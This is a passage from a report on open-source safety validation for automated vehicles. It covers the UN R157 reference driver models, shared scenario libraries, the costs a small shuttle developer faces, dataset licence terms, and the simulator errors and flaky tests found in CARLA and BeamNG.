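The European Commission's in-house research service, the Joint Research Centre (JRC), has published code for these rules, so developers don't have to write their own. A footnote in the regulation links to it. According to JRC's guide to the code, *Regulation 157 Safety Models*, it covers both model drivers and the formula, as well as Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, the driving rules that Corso and colleagues used to assign blame. The user can set the speeds, the starting distance and the sideways speed with a one-line command,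 and the code needs only free Python libraries. The code shows what a reference driver would do, so a company still has to run its own system through the same scenarios and compare the results.

The JRC team that designed the Fuzzy Safety Model also compared it with the other three. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* (2022) reports that their model was the best of the four at classifying scenarios when tested against real traffic data, and that braking in anticipation greatly reduces the number of unpreventable crashes. This comparison helped get the model into the regulation.

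Independent researchers reached a less favourable conclusion about both model drivers. Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, studied 38 near-crashes on American roads in which one car cut in front of another. They reconstructed the movements of both cars from video and replaced the human driver's braking with each model's. Without any braking, 24 of the 38 would have ended in a crash.

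The first model braked in 34 of the 38 events, typically half a second later than the human had, and crashed in three of them. It didn't brake in the other four, none of which led to a crash. All three crashes involved a car that moved sideways quickly. The model uses the same reaction time however abrupt the cut-in is, whereas human drivers seem to react faster when a situation is urgent.

The Fuzzy Safety Model had no crashes, but it typically braked 0.7 seconds before the human did, and more than two seconds before in five events. It once braked for a car two lanes away.

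Olleja and colleagues believe that the drivers in their sample were about average or slightly worse, so a careful driver ought to react earlier than they did, which makes the first model's delays look worse. If a benchmark crashes where ordinary people don't, a manufacturer could use it to excuse a crash that a careful driver would have prevented. A benchmark that brakes too early can be unfair to the manufacturer. It may avoid a crash only because it braked for a harmless wobble a second earlier, and the system then has to do better than any careful human would.

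The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The JRC researchers used everyday motorway traffic, while Olleja and colleagues used near-crashes, which are closer to the situations the models are designed for. But 38 events from one country are too few to establish the right reaction time. The researchers could run the test because open-source versions of both models already existed for esmini.

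The JRC has continued to work on its model. Dona, Mattas and colleagues (2026) let a reference driver change lanes as well as brake to avoid a collision, which makes the benchmark stricter, especially when the speed difference is large. Vass, Mattas and colleagues (2026) used the Fuzzy Safety Model to grade preventable cut-ins by difficulty, and ran a test campaign to check the grades. The grades could help a small developer choose a few informative tests instead of hundreds of easy ones.

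A developer can't assume that regulators everywhere will accept the published models. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* contains a proposed explanation of the newer UN rules for automated driving. It treats the competent and careful driver as a general concept and doesn't presume that any one approach is better. Manufacturers would have to explain how they apply the concept.

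### Voyage gives its procedures away

Voyage was a start-up that ran self-driving minivans in retirement communities. In April 2018, a month after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, Voyage published *Open Autonomous Safety* (2018), a collection of its safety procedures, under the MIT licence. The company had about 60 employees when it was sold three years later, and probably had fewer in 2018.

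Edelstein reports in *Startup Voyage Wants to Open Source Self-Driving Car Safety* that the release included a list of the real-world scenarios Voyage used in testing and documents on how it checked components such as sensors. It also included fault-injection code, which makes hardware or software fail on command. Engineers can use such code to cut off a sensor while the van is moving and check that the van still stops safely. A toolkit let other people write their own scenarios.

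Voyage said it released the collection to raise safety standards across the field rather than to benefit the company, and hoped it would become an industry standard. It compared the project to Linux, which a community of volunteers turned from a flawed experiment into a dependable operating system. Pyle (2018) reported in *The Open Source Solution to Autonomous Safety* that Voyage's chief executive, Oliver Cameron, looked forward to contributions from companies around the world. Pyle thought the project could also give companies and regulators a common language, but considered Waymo's participation critical. Edelstein noted that the release would improve Voyage's public image, but would produce better procedures only if many people took part.

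Martyn Thomas (2018), a specialist in safety-critical software, asked in *Open Source Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, on a mailing list for safety engineers, whether Cameron had a view on how much testing would be enough and why, and on what to do after a software change. He still expected the release to be useful to academics who study how companies develop such software.

Nobody can answer the first part of his question with a scenario list. A van's passes on a hundred scenarios can't be converted into a failure rate, because the scenarios are not a random sample of trips. Someone would also have to show that the list covers the dangers in that community. The second part is about cost. A pass applies only to the version of the software that achieved it, so a cautious company would repeat the tests after every change. Repeating them is cheap in simulation but expensive on a test track with real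 vans.

Outsiders made few, if any, lasting contributions to the project. Voyage created the repository on 13 April 2018, and the last change came 52 days later, on 4 June, so any outside contributions date from those weeks. By August 2024, users had made 93 copies on GitHub and given the project 177 stars, and five issues were open. A later count by awesome.facts.dev, almost eight years after the last change, showed two more stars and no more copies.

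Cruise, a self-driving company backed by General Motors, bought Voyage in March 2021. Most of Voyage's employees joined Cruise, and Cameron became its vice president of product, according to The Robot Report (2021). The open project had by then been inactive for almost three years, but anyone may still use and adapt the files.

A difference between Linux and Voyage's list may explain part of the failure. Programmers who fix a fault in Linux usually run Linux themselves, so they benefit from the fix at once. A company that contributes a scenario to Voyage's list already has the scenario. It has to remove confidential details and explain the scenario to strangers, and its competitors get most of the benefit. Few companies therefore have a reason to add to such a list, even though many might be glad to use it.

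### Safety Pool trades scenarios for credits

The Safety Pool Scenario Database is meant to encourage companies to share scenarios. WMG, a department of the University of Warwick, works on it with regulators and developers. A company receives credits for submitting a scenario and spends them to access others. Brook-Jones (2022) explains in *Safety Pool grants public access to scenario database for automated vehicles* that the database scores each contribution on its individuality and validity. A scenario unlike the existing ones should therefore earn more than a near-duplicate, and one that makes no physical sense should earn little.

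When the database opened to the public in September 2022, it held more than 250,000 scenarios, and over 450 organisations had enrolled since March 2021. It is unclear how much the database has grown since then. Some organisations may have enrolled without downloading or testing anything.

The number of scenarios is a poor measure of their variety. Trying twelve values for each of the cut-in's five parameters gives 12⁵ = 248,832 scenarios, almost as many as the whole Safety Pool database had in 2022, and all of them are cut-ins. Safety Pool covers much more than this, including city streets, motorways, different weather and low-speed shuttles. But a credit system still has to reward originality, because otherwise a company could earn unlimited credits by changing one number at a time.

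The system is less generous than Voyage's to a firm with little to contribute. The hospital shuttle company has one campus and perhaps two vehicles, while a large carmaker can extract scenarios from thousands of cars. The companies that most need other people's scenarios may therefore have the fewest credits. The focus on originality helps a little, because an ambulance reversing across a visitor's path may be rarer in the database than another motorway cut-in. The shuttle company could also write scenarios from the hospital's accident reports without doing any driving. But it would need someone who can turn those reports into valid files, and it would have to do this before seeing much of what the database offered.

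The exchange also can't make companies share their most valuable scenarios. A scenario that recently caused a company's own car to crash is useful to others, but it reveals a weakness. A sensible company might submit it only after fixing the fault, or earn the same credits with a less revealing one.

The files use OpenSCENARIO 1.1 and OpenDRIVE 1.6, so a buyer isn't tied to one simulator. In 2022, Britain's vehicle approval authority, the Vehicle Certification Agency, was evaluating the database for use in approving automated vehicles. If regulators adopt it, developers will have more reason to join than the credits alone.

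### The open safety stack and the seatbelt

In Mobility Engineering in February 2026, Mohammad Musa and Muhammad Zain Khawaja proposed that the industry share scenarios, metrics and test tools, which they call an "open safety stack". Companies would keep their driving models, data, integration work, user interfaces and fleet operating methods private.

The article in Mobility Engineering describes how this would change an engineer's work. The same scenario file would run in several simulators. After each software change, the company would rerun a shared core set of tests as well as its own, which partly answers the second half of Thomas's question. The software would then export the results in a standard form for regulators. If a vehicle met a rare danger on the road, its developer would remove private details and add the scenario to the common set. Musa and Khawaja also advise developers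 to publish metrics with tolerances, because a reproducible metric is more useful than a perfect one that nobody can reproduce. To address the worry that companies would tune their systems to the tests, they briefly suggest publishing extra measures that expose such tuning.

They compare their proposal to the three-point seatbelt. Nils Bohlin, an engineer at Volvo, introduced it in 1959, and Volvo opened the patent so that any carmaker could use the design. They credit it with saving more than a million lives.

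The comparison works as a business argument. Volvo gave its competitors a safety feature and kept selling cars, so sharing a safety baseline need not ruin a company.

The seatbelt comparison works less well as a prediction about safety. A seatbelt protects the person wearing it in a crash, even if nobody at the car company understands crash mechanics. A scenario library produces evidence, and it makes a car safer only if the developer runs the tests in a realistic simulator, recognises failures and fixes them. Seatbelts also fit most cars with modest changes, whereas a motorway scenario is no use for testing a campus shuttle. And Volvo could release a finished design once, but a scenario library needs constant additions and corrections, which Voyage's project failed to sustain.

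The crash-test dummy would be a closer comparison. A common dummy lets different laboratories measure the same crash in the same way, but it doesn't protect anyone directly. Cars became safer because regulators, buyers and engineers acted on the measurements. An open safety stack would also depend on such groups acting on its results.

Both authors have a professional interest in the proposal. Musa is chief executive of Deepen AI, which sells tools to developers of automated vehicles, and he was already promoting Safety Pool in 2022. Khawaja works for the Autoware Foundation, whose free driving software would be easier to adopt if the evidence for its safety were also free.

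The Open Source Safety Consortium, whose founding members include Polymath Robotics, plans to publish open-source components together with their hazard analyses, safety requirements, tests, assumptions and known gaps. Its first example is a protective stop, which halts a machine when something goes wrong. The consortium plans to release the firmware, hardware designs and a draft safety case. The prototype is not yet certified, and the consortium warns users to test it carefully before using it in production.

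## What smaller developers save and what they still pay

The consortium's protective stop will be free to download, but a company that wants one on its own machine will have to buy the parts, wire them in and show that the machine stops. Released validation software also removes only some costs, and most of what remains is engineers' time, which small companies have least of.

Suppose the hospital shuttle company has 20 employees, several of them programmers. It wants to test its driving software in simulation every night, using free tools wherever it can.

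### Licence fees against integration work

A free simulator saves the company a licence fee and, more importantly, the work of writing a simulator. The company still has to connect its own software to the simulator, as Norden and colleagues had to do with openpilot.

*Simulation software requirements*, a discussion among Autoware developers that began around 2019, shows some of the other work. One developer had tried CARLA and found it slow with the graphics on and very hard to build from source. The simulated car seemed to turn more sharply than a real one, and the simulated lidar treated the car as a plain box. Another participant replied that nobody could fix any of this without details of the tests and their results.

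CARLA has changed a great deal since then, but the complaint about steering shows the kind of work that developers still have to do after downloading a free simulator. If the virtual shuttle turns too sharply, it will dodge a visitor whom the real shuttle would hit. Somebody has to drive the real shuttle round some cones, measure its path and adjust the model until the two agree. The reply is also typical of free software. A customer of a commercial supplier can usually ring a support desk, whereas the user of a free tool has to write a precise bug report, with no guarantee of a fix, or fix the fault alone.

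A simpler simulator might save some of this work. Contributors to the same discussion recommended Gazebo and Webots, two general robot simulators under the Apache 2.0 licence that don't depend on a commercial game engine. The contributor who recommended Gazebo admitted it wasn't aimed at cars. But a shuttle that never exceeds 25 km/h on a private campus has a lot in common with a large delivery robot, so the company may not need a simulator made for motorways.

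Small tools that read a standard file take the least work to adopt. Cruise, the self-driving company that later bought Voyage, released Webviz, which displays a vehicle's recorded data in a web browser. An engineer could drag in a log from the Robot Operating System, a widely used set of robot software, and view it immediately. More than a thousand engineers used Webviz in the year after Cruise first developed it, according to Design News (2019). A company whose shuttle already produced such logs would have had almost nothing to integrate.

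### Ready-made methods against expertise

With a free search algorithm, the company doesn't have to invent its own, but it still has to define failures and disturbances. To define them, it needs someone who knows hospital traffic and someone who knows probability, and the two have to talk to each other.

Published experience can replace some of this expertise. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) presents a driving model that plans a path directly from camera images, and the lab released it with a log of more than 50 experiments, including failed ones. Two known faults shaped the training method. In the "copycat problem", the model learns that a car's speed rarely changes, so it keeps its current speed and brakes too late when the car ahead slows down. In the other, the model steers towards the navigation points on its route even when one lies off the road.

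KE:SAI describes these as training problems, but a tester can turn both into scenarios. In one, the shuttle would follow an ambulance at a steady speed for a minute before the ambulance gently slows. In the other, a navigation point would be placed two metres beyond the kerb. A small company can get both ideas from an afternoon's reading if one of its engineers recognises them as test ideas. They are most useful if the shuttle's software learned to drive in a similar way.

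### Free code against computing

Smaller developers still have to pay for the computers that run free code. The best figures on how far open work can reduce this cost come from training driving software rather than testing it.

Researchers at Apple trained a driving policy, GIGAFLOW, through self-play, in which simulated cars learn by driving among each other, without recordings of human drivers. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025) reports a training run of 1.6 billion km in under ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors (GPUs). At public cloud rates, the run cost under $5 per million km, so less than $8,000 in total.

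Some industrial teams reproduced the result, but none released a version that drove as well. Charraut, Jaeger and colleagues offer one in *Announcing OpenGigaflow*, after a year of work by Valeo, KE:SAI and the Emerge Lab at New York University. They say it matches the original training recipe on one GPU instead of eight, and that its trained agents perform as well as GIGAFLOW's on planning benchmarks. If the single GPU ran for as long as the original eight and each GPU-hour cost the same, a run would cost about $1,000 instead of $8,000.

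Better code probably explains only part of that saving. Charraut and colleagues report that the simulator ran 10.5 million agent steps per second on eight NVIDIA RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell cards, a recent graphics card model. Each step moves one simulated road user forward by one tick of the clock. An earlier simulator called Nocturne ran roughly 2,000 steps per second, and agents trained in it for about two days on one GPU reached their goals 80% of the time, according to Emerge Lab. The two simulators ran on different hardware and did different amounts of work per step, so the ratio of their speeds doesn't measure how much the newer code saves.

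KE:SAI's model differs because it learns from recorded camera images. Training it takes less than a day on one machine with eight NVIDIA H100 GPUs. The lab used about 1,800 hours of public driving data, whereas NVIDIA trained its Alpamayo 1 model on 80,000 hours of its own data. KE:SAI reports that its much smaller model beats Alpamayo 1 and 1.5 in the AlpaSim simulator. About seven of the 1,800 hours came from AlpaSim's own training scenes, which may have helped.

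These results all concern training and driving on benchmarks. They show that a small team can now afford to train a capable driving model, but they provide very little evidence about the cost of checking whether the model is safe on a particular campus. Cheap training may even increase the cost of validation, since a company that can retrain every week has a new version to test each time.

A company could use OpenGigaflow more directly for testing by making its agents the other traffic in a simulation. These agents react to the tested vehicle, unlike the replayed cars in the AlpaSim challenge. But they learned entirely from synthetic driving, so the company would first have to compare their behaviour with real drivers'. It would also need a separate model for hospital visitors on foot.

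The GIGAFLOW paper also gives a rough price for testing. Its machine simulated 7.2 million km per hour. At $5 per million km, that is at most $36 an hour, or $4.50 per GPU. At this rate, the choice of search method can affect the total cost more than any licence fee. In the earlier example of a one-in-a-million failure, plain random simulation needed about 19 million runs, while multilevel splitting needed 51,000 at best. If each run occupies one GPU for 30 seconds, the random runs cost about $710,000 and the splitting runs about $1,900. The company can get the splitting algorithm free from a published survey.

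Memory and storage cost money too. According to NVIDIA, the Alpamayo 1 model needs a GPU with at least 24 GB of memory, and the accompanying open dataset takes up 100 TB. Downloading all of it over a one-gigabit-per-second connection would take more than nine days.

Running everything on one computer can also be a false economy. In the Autoware discussion, an experienced user advised against putting the simulator and the driving software on the same machine if the aim is to see how the driving software performs. The two programs compete for the processor, so the shuttle's software may brake late in simulation only because the simulator was using the processor to draw scenery.

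### Shared scenarios against the company's own roads

A free scenario library saves the shuttle company from writing hundreds of files. An engineer first has to remove scenarios outside the shuttle's operational design domain, such as those with motorways, snow or speeds above 25 km/h, then change the speeds, distances and road layouts in the rest. The company still has to write the scenarios specific to a hospital.

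Pass criteria need the same treatment. The UN rule for motorway cut-ins assumes that a car can brake at 6 m/s² after a delay of 0.35 seconds. Suppose a cyclist at 15 km/h moves in front of the shuttle, which is travelling at 25 km/h. Under the motorway assumption, the shuttle can avoid a collision if the gap is more than 1.6 metres. But the shuttle brakes at only 3 m/s² because it carries frail passengers, so it needs 2.3 metres. If the company copied the motorway threshold, it would fail its own software for collisions the shuttle could not avoid. It might also decide that the shuttle's brakes are too gentle, but a scenario library can't answer that design question.

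Recorded data has faults that users must work around. nuPlan, a planning dataset from the self-driving company Motional, contains about 1,280 hours of driving in four cities. py123d's *nuPlan*, a guide for software that converts driving datasets to a common format, warns that the maps are two-dimensional, that the sensor data is out of sync with the vehicle's recorded position, and that some boxes marking other road users are inaccurate.

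nuPlan's traffic light labels are a more serious problem. They are inferred from vehicle movements, so when a driver runs a red light, the light may be labeled green. A company that used this data to estimate how often drivers run red lights could get a figure that is far too low, and its search would then treat a real danger as unlikely.

### Licence terms that affect a company

A copyleft licence usually causes a company less trouble than people expect. The shuttle company can modify S-TaLiRo, which is under the GPL, and run it on its own computers without publishing anything. It would have to share the source code only if it gave its modified version to someone else, such as a customer who wanted to repeat the tests.

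A free tool can still require paid software. Most of the tools in the 2020 survey need MATLAB, so a company without it has to buy it, along with any add-on products the tool requires. If the company's driving software is written in another language, it also has to connect that software to MATLAB. DENSO would have had no extra cost, because its braking system was already a Simulink model. A start-up that works in Python would do better to begin with the AST Toolbox, which doesn't need MATLAB.

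Developers have argued at length over game engine licences. CARLA's own code is under the MIT licence, but it runs on Unreal Engine, which has separate terms set by Epic Games. In *Simulation software requirements*, one participant quoted Epic's then-current terms, a royalty of 5% on a product's gross revenue above $3,000 per quarter. He wanted CARLA removed from the list of candidate simulators for Autoware to protect users from an unexpected bill. German Ros, speaking for CARLA, replied that he had discussed the matter with several legal teams, and that only someone who tried to sell CARLA itself would have to contact Epic. He said that Toyota, GM and Valeo had not found this limiting.

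On that reading, the shuttle company would owe nothing, because it sells shuttles rather than simulators. If it later wanted to sell its test set-up to other hospitals, it would have to ask Epic first. But the terms in the discussion are years old, so the company should read Epic's current ones, including any fees for businesses outside the games industry.

A small company is most likely to go wrong with data licences, because the names of the datasets suggest more freedom than the terms allow. The Waymo Open Dataset is free for research, teaching, scientific publication and personal experiments. Under the licence from Waymo (2025), nobody may use the data, or a model trained on it, to operate a vehicle or help operate one. As an example of unacceptable use, Waymo's *FAQ* describes an engineer at a self-driving company who trains a temporary prototype on the data, for use only on a test track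 until the company has its own recordings.

Users also agree not to enforce any rights in work developed with the dataset against Waymo, and the licence covers inventions as well as software. If an engineer at the shuttle company used the data to invent a better way to predict pedestrians' movements, Waymo could use the invention without the company suing it. Waymo will discuss a different licence with anyone who wants to use the data commercially.

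Calling the work "research" doesn't help much either. Torc Robotics, which develops self-driving trucks, sets the terms for its TruckDrive dataset in its *Commercial Use Policy* (2026). Under the policy, internal research at a self-driving company counts as commercial use, as does product development at a start-up that has no revenue yet. An academic who uses the data while working for a company is also a commercial user. A company may publish benchmark results based on the data, but it needs a commercial licence to use those results to guide its own product.

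Even finding out which terms apply can be hard. Motional (2021) offers nuPlan free for academic use and sells licences for commercial use. py123d's guide lists a non-commercial Creative Commons licence, Motional's own terms and the Apache 2.0 licence, without saying which covers what. AWS's *nuPlan*, the dataset's entry in Amazon's public registry, lists the licence only as "Commercial", which an engineer could take as permission for commercial use. The shuttle company should ask Motional to confirm in writing which terms apply.

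| Release | Main terms | Can the shuttle company use it for its product? |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo Open Dataset | Non-commercial | Not without a separate licence |
| Waymax, Waymo's simulator | Non-commercial | Not without permission |
| Argoverse | Code under MIT, data non-commercial | The code only |
| nuPlan | Data free for academic use | After an agreement with Motional |
| TruckDrive | Non-commercial | Only with a commercial licence |
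| NVIDIA's driving dataset | Commercial use allowed, with conditions | Yes, within those conditions |

Waymax's licence has "for Non-Commercial Use" in its name, according to a copy of the project page. Argoverse's *Terms and Conditions* set permissive terms for the code and restrictive ones for the data, a split that is common in this field.

NVIDIA's dataset is the most useful of these to a company, but its terms are poorly suited to producing safety evidence. The agreement in NVIDIA's *PhysicalAI Autonomous Vehicles NCore* allows internal development of automated vehicles "using NVIDIA technology". An earlier copy of the main dataset's terms has the same wording. A company whose shuttle runs on another maker's chips would need to ask a lawyer whether it qualifies.

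The agreement expires 12 months after the first download, and the company must then destroy its copies. An assessor might ask the company two years later to repeat a test that used scenes from the dataset. The company may be able to accept the terms again and download a new copy, but NVIDIA can change the data or stop offering it in the meantime.

A confidentiality clause also covers benchmarking results and any performance data relating to the dataset, which a company may share only with its own authorised users. Read literally, this would stop the shuttle company from putting such results in a safety case for an outside assessor unless NVIDIA agreed. NVIDIA may never enforce the clause that way, but a company should ask NVIDIA before it builds an argument on those results.

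These terms also affect the KE:SAI recipe. About 1,650 of its 1,800 hours of training data come from NVIDIA's dataset, and another 124 come from Motional's nuPlan. The code is open and the data is public, but a company that wants to repeat the training for a product must meet both NVIDIA's and Motional's terms.

### A year's budget for a company of twenty

Suppose that each night the shuttle company runs 10,000 scenarios of 30 seconds. That is 300,000 seconds, or about 83 hours of driving. If the simulator runs at real-time speed and each run needs one GPU, the company has to pay for about 83 GPU-hours. It could finish within ten hours by renting nine GPUs at once.

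At $4.50 per GPU-hour, a night costs about $375 and a year about $137,000. The rate is an upper limit based on cloud prices that researchers published in 2025, so 2026 quotes may differ, and a cheaper card may be good enough for the simulator. The engineers' time in the next table is costed at an assumed $150,000 per person per year, including overheads.

| Cost | First year | Each later year |
|---|---|---|
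| Software licences | $0 | $0 |
| Cloud computing | $137,000 | $137,000 |
| Connecting the software, building the campus map and the vehicle model (1.5 engineer-years) | $225,000 | $0 |
| Defining failures and disturbances, reviewing results (half an engineer) | $75,000 | $75,000 |
| Upkeep (half an engineer) | $0 | $75,000 |
| Total | $437,000 | $287,000 |

Two people, a tenth of the company's staff, would spend the first year on this work, and their time would make up more than two thirds of the cost. The budget excludes track tests, road trials, storage and the assessor's fees, and it is realistic only if the company can hire an engineer who has done similar work.

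The computing bill depends heavily on the simulator's speed. Simulating several cameras and a lidar might slow the simulator to half of real time, which would double the bill to $274,000 a year. With the graphics off, it might run ten times faster than real time, for about $14,000 a year. The company could test its planning software every night and run the full test with cameras once a week, for about $53,000 a year, but a fault in the camera software might then go unnoticed for six days.

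Training looks cheap compared with testing. At the same hourly rate, one run of KE:SAI's recipe, which takes a full day on eight GPUs, would cost $864, or about as much as two and a half nights of testing.

It makes more sense for the company to keep the scenario, the random seed and the exact software version, and recreate the few runs that matter, than to store the recordings. NVIDIA's dataset takes up about 58 GB per hour of driving. If the simulated sensors produced data at that rate, the company would fill nearly 5 TB every night.

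Somebody also has to review the failures. If 1% of the runs fail, there are 100 failures to review every morning. At five minutes each, that takes more than eight hours, but the company has budgeted for only half of one engineer's time. Most of the 100 will probably be variations on a few faults, so a tool that groups similar failures would help this company more than one that finds another 100.

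The company should compare the price of a commercial simulator with this total rather than with zero. Prices depend on the number of users and the features, so the company needs a quotation, but it can work out in advance what the licence would be worth. If a supplier's ready-made connections and support halved the integration work, the company would save $112,500 in the first year and could sensibly pay up to that much. If they saved only one month of one engineer's work, the limit would be $12,500.

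### Who gains the most

Large companies use open tools too. Cruise had General Motors behind it when it released Webviz, and a Cruise engineer wrote in a post quoted by Design News that much of the company's technology would have been impossible without open-source resources. Valeo, which has €20.9 billion in annual sales, helped write OpenGigaflow and now has engineers who know the code because they worked on it. A small company that downloads the same code has to learn it from the documentation.

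A large company can also spread the fixed costs over more vehicles. If the shuttle company builds two vehicles, its first-year budget comes to about $218,000 per vehicle. A manufacturer with the same budget and 1,000 vehicles would pay $437 per vehicle. Open release removes a cost that both companies would otherwise have, but the remaining costs are much higher per vehicle for the small company.

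The large company, however, could have managed without the release. Industrial teams reproduced GIGAFLOW privately, and a carmaker can pay for a commercial simulator or write its own. Without a free simulator, a company of 20 people may do hardly any simulation. It saves fewer dollars than the large company, but the free simulator may determine whether it can test rare dangers before passengers encounter them.

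Private driving data remains the biggest advantage of large companies, and it matters more for validation than KE:SAI's benchmark results suggest. A model can learn to drive well from 1,800 hours of data, but that is too little to estimate reliably how often rare events happen. According to KE:SAI, NVIDIA probably selected its 80,000 training hours from more than a million. Motional describes extreme cases that drivers meet only once in 1,000 hours. A fair sample of 1,800 hours would contain about two examples of such an event, and a million hours would contain about 1,000. The relative error of a frequency estimated from n independent events is roughly 1/√n, so an estimate from the smaller sample could easily be off by 70%, and one from the larger sample by about 3%.

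A narrow operational design domain makes this disadvantage smaller. Two shuttles that each run ten hours a day for 250 days a year record 5,000 hours, all on the campus they serve and among the pedestrians who use it. A million hours of city and motorway driving might not include a single hospital ambulance bay. Open tools are therefore likely to be most useful to small companies that have a few good programmers, a small area to cover and recordings of their own. The free tools will leave most of the problem unsolved for a company that hopes to drive everywhere, and a company without programmers may be better off paying a supplier.

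None of the savings above measures safety on real roads. Charraut and colleagues measured computing speed and benchmark scores, and so did KE:SAI. The timed comparison that OpenSBT's developers planned would measure how much work a free framework saves, which a small company needs to know for its budget. An effect on injuries would be much harder to detect. A company with two slow shuttles might go years without hurting anyone, whether its tests were good or bad, so researchers would have to follow many such companies or count near misses.

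## Errors that every user of a shared tool inherits

A company that downloads a simulator also gets the simulator's mistakes. If the shuttle company writes its own simulator and gets the brakes wrong, the mistake affects only its own evidence. Everyone who tests in CARLA gets the wrong answer if CARLA contains the same mistake, and they won't notice it by comparing results with each other.

### Where the errors come from

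The shuttle in the earlier example travels at 6 metres per second and needs 6 metres to brake to a stop. A visitor steps out 9 metres ahead and stands still. If the simulated software takes 0.4 seconds to recognise her, the shuttle covers 2.4 metres before braking and stops 0.6 metres short of her. It passes the test narrowly, since another tenth of a second of delay would use up the whole margin.

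| Part | Error | Simulated shuttle | Real shuttle | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | Simulated brakes reach full force at once, but real ones take 0.4 s, which adds about 1.2 m | Stops in time | Hits her | Missed failure |
| Camera images | The drawn visitor stands out clearly, but a real one against low sun takes 0.2 s longer to recognise | Stops in time | Hits her | Missed failure |
| Other people | The simulated visitor walks on towards the shuttle, but a real one would stand still | Hits her | Stops in time | False failure |
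| Timing | The simulator slows the driving software by 0.2 s because they share a processor | Hits her | Stops in time | False failure |
| Checker | The program that decides pass or fail counts any gap under 1 m as a collision | Stops in time, but the checker reports a collision | Stops in time | False failure |

Any of these errors can also hide a real failure. For example, a checker that measured the gap from the front axle instead of the bumper would pass a shuttle that had already touched her. False failures waste engineers' time but give them a reason to check the simulator, whereas a missed failure looks like a pass, so usually nobody investigates it.

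Innes and Ramamoorthy (2022), in *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling*, propose a way to run simulated tests without realistic camera images. They ran an obstacle detector on real photographs and trained a small model to predict when it would miss something, based on facts such as the obstacle's distance and how much of it was hidden. The simulator then needs to supply only those facts. However, the model leaves out the weather, the time of day and reflections from the road, and it can't represent a detector reporting an obstacle where there is none. If many developers used this model, none of their tests would simulate low sun blinding the camera.

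The calculation that turns simulated runs into a failure probability can be wrong too. Innes and Ramamoorthy used two versions of importance sampling, with the same detector model, to estimate the probability of a crash in one braking scenario. A simple version gave about 3 × 10⁻⁴⁸ and their adaptive version about 5 × 10⁻¹⁵. The simple version's standard error was only about 18% of its estimate, so a user who saw only that result would have had no reason to doubt it.

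### Whether the same test gives the same result twice

A test is flaky if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails on unchanged software. Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, measured how often this happens in CARLA and in BeamNG, another driving simulator. They fixed the random seeds where they could, made the simulators wait for the test program before each step, and ran every test ten times. They used 1,000 tests for each set-up, except for the slow TransFuser model, which got 100.

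The table gives the share of tests whose verdict changed between runs.

| Set-up | Staying in lane | Distance from other cars | Distance from fixed objects | Reaching the destination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, built-in driver | 6.0% | 6.6% | 16.3% | 4.0% |
| CARLA, Pylot | 1.2% | 6.4% | 0% | 0% |
| CARLA, TransFuser | 40% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| BeamNG, built-in driver | 66.9% | 74.4% | 32.8% | 22.7% |
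| BeamNG, built-in driver, empty one-lane road | 0.9% | – | – | – |

BeamNG and its built-in driver were very unreliable in traffic but almost perfectly repeatable on an empty road. The two set-ups measured lane departures differently, but the gap in reliability is so large that scene complexity probably matters a great deal. A developer therefore can't assume that a simulator will be as flaky in one test as it was in another.

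Two members of Amini's team watched videos of 40 flaky tests in CARLA. In one, the streets disappeared and the car was no longer on the ground. In 11 others, vehicles were unstable; for example, a tested car suddenly started to spin. The other 28 showed ordinary variation, such as a car that hit another vehicle in some runs but not others. The team would discard only the test in which the streets disappeared.

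*Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reports that 1% to 5% of the tests were flaky and that the researchers discarded them when they built their dataset. Discarding them makes the dataset tidier, but an engineer may need to see a test that sometimes ends in a crash.

Running a test once can also miss a failure. When Amini and colleagues ran 1,000 Pylot tests once each, 19 failed the requirement to keep a distance from other cars. When they ran each test ten times, 66 failed at least once. Running 10,000 different tests once each may be a better way to find failures, since it takes the same number of simulations and, at 19 per 1,000, would have found about 190. Repetition is worthwhile when a developer needs to know whether one particular test passes, for example after a software update.

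Some of the paper's other figures are hard to reconcile. For the built-in CARLA driver, running each test ten times found 645 failures of the same requirement, while running each test once found none. But if only about 66 tests in 1,000 change verdict, most of those 645 should have failed every time, so single runs should have caught them. The Pylot and BeamNG figures don't have this problem.

In *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin ran each of Bench2Drive's 220 short routes ten times in CARLA 0.9.15, with TransFuser++, a successor to TransFuser, as the driver. The number of safety violations changed between runs on 96 routes (43.6%). This definition of flakiness is broader than Amini and colleagues' because it includes a route with one collision in some runs and two in others. An earlier workshop paper by Osikowicz,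 McMinn and Shin, *Empirically evaluating flaky tests for autonomous driving systems in simulated environments* (2025), put the share at over 31%.

One motorway cut-in had six different outcomes in ten runs. In one run, a car accelerated past the tested car and cut in front of it, causing a severe crash that ended the test. In another, the other car was still behind the tested car when it changed lanes, and the tested car recovered from a gentler collision and finished the route. Collisions with other vehicles were among the results that varied most, while collisions with pedestrians hardly varied, so the problem matters less when testing a hospital shuttle than a motorway lorry.

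Osikowicz and colleagues also tested MetaDrive, a simpler open-source simulator, and found that only 3 of 1,000 scenarios were flaky. They don't use this result to rank the simulators, because the driver and the scenarios were different and MetaDrive's scenes had no pedestrians.

To find where the differences began, they compared the sensor readings and driving commands from repeated runs. In 217 of the 220 CARLA scenarios, the runs diverged within the first three sensor readings, or about 0.15 seconds. The most likely cause is therefore the way the simulator starts a scenario, and fixing it could make CARLA much more repeatable. Their similarity score for two CARLA runs fell below 10% after 12 seconds, but the runs were more alike than that suggests. The score multiplies hundreds of comparisons together, so an average match of 99.5% per comparison is enough to make it that low.

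Osikowicz and colleagues suggest several general causes. Game engines run many tasks in parallel and may finish them in a different order each time. Computers round numbers, and small rounding differences can grow. Some programs schedule work by the real clock, so a slow computer can produce a different drive from a fast one. CARLA 0.9.15 also has a known fault in its collision checker, which may explain part of the variation in collisions.

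All 220 CARLA scenarios diverged to some extent. This is a particular problem for adaptive stress testing when it controls only the random seed, because replaying the same seeds must recreate the same situation.

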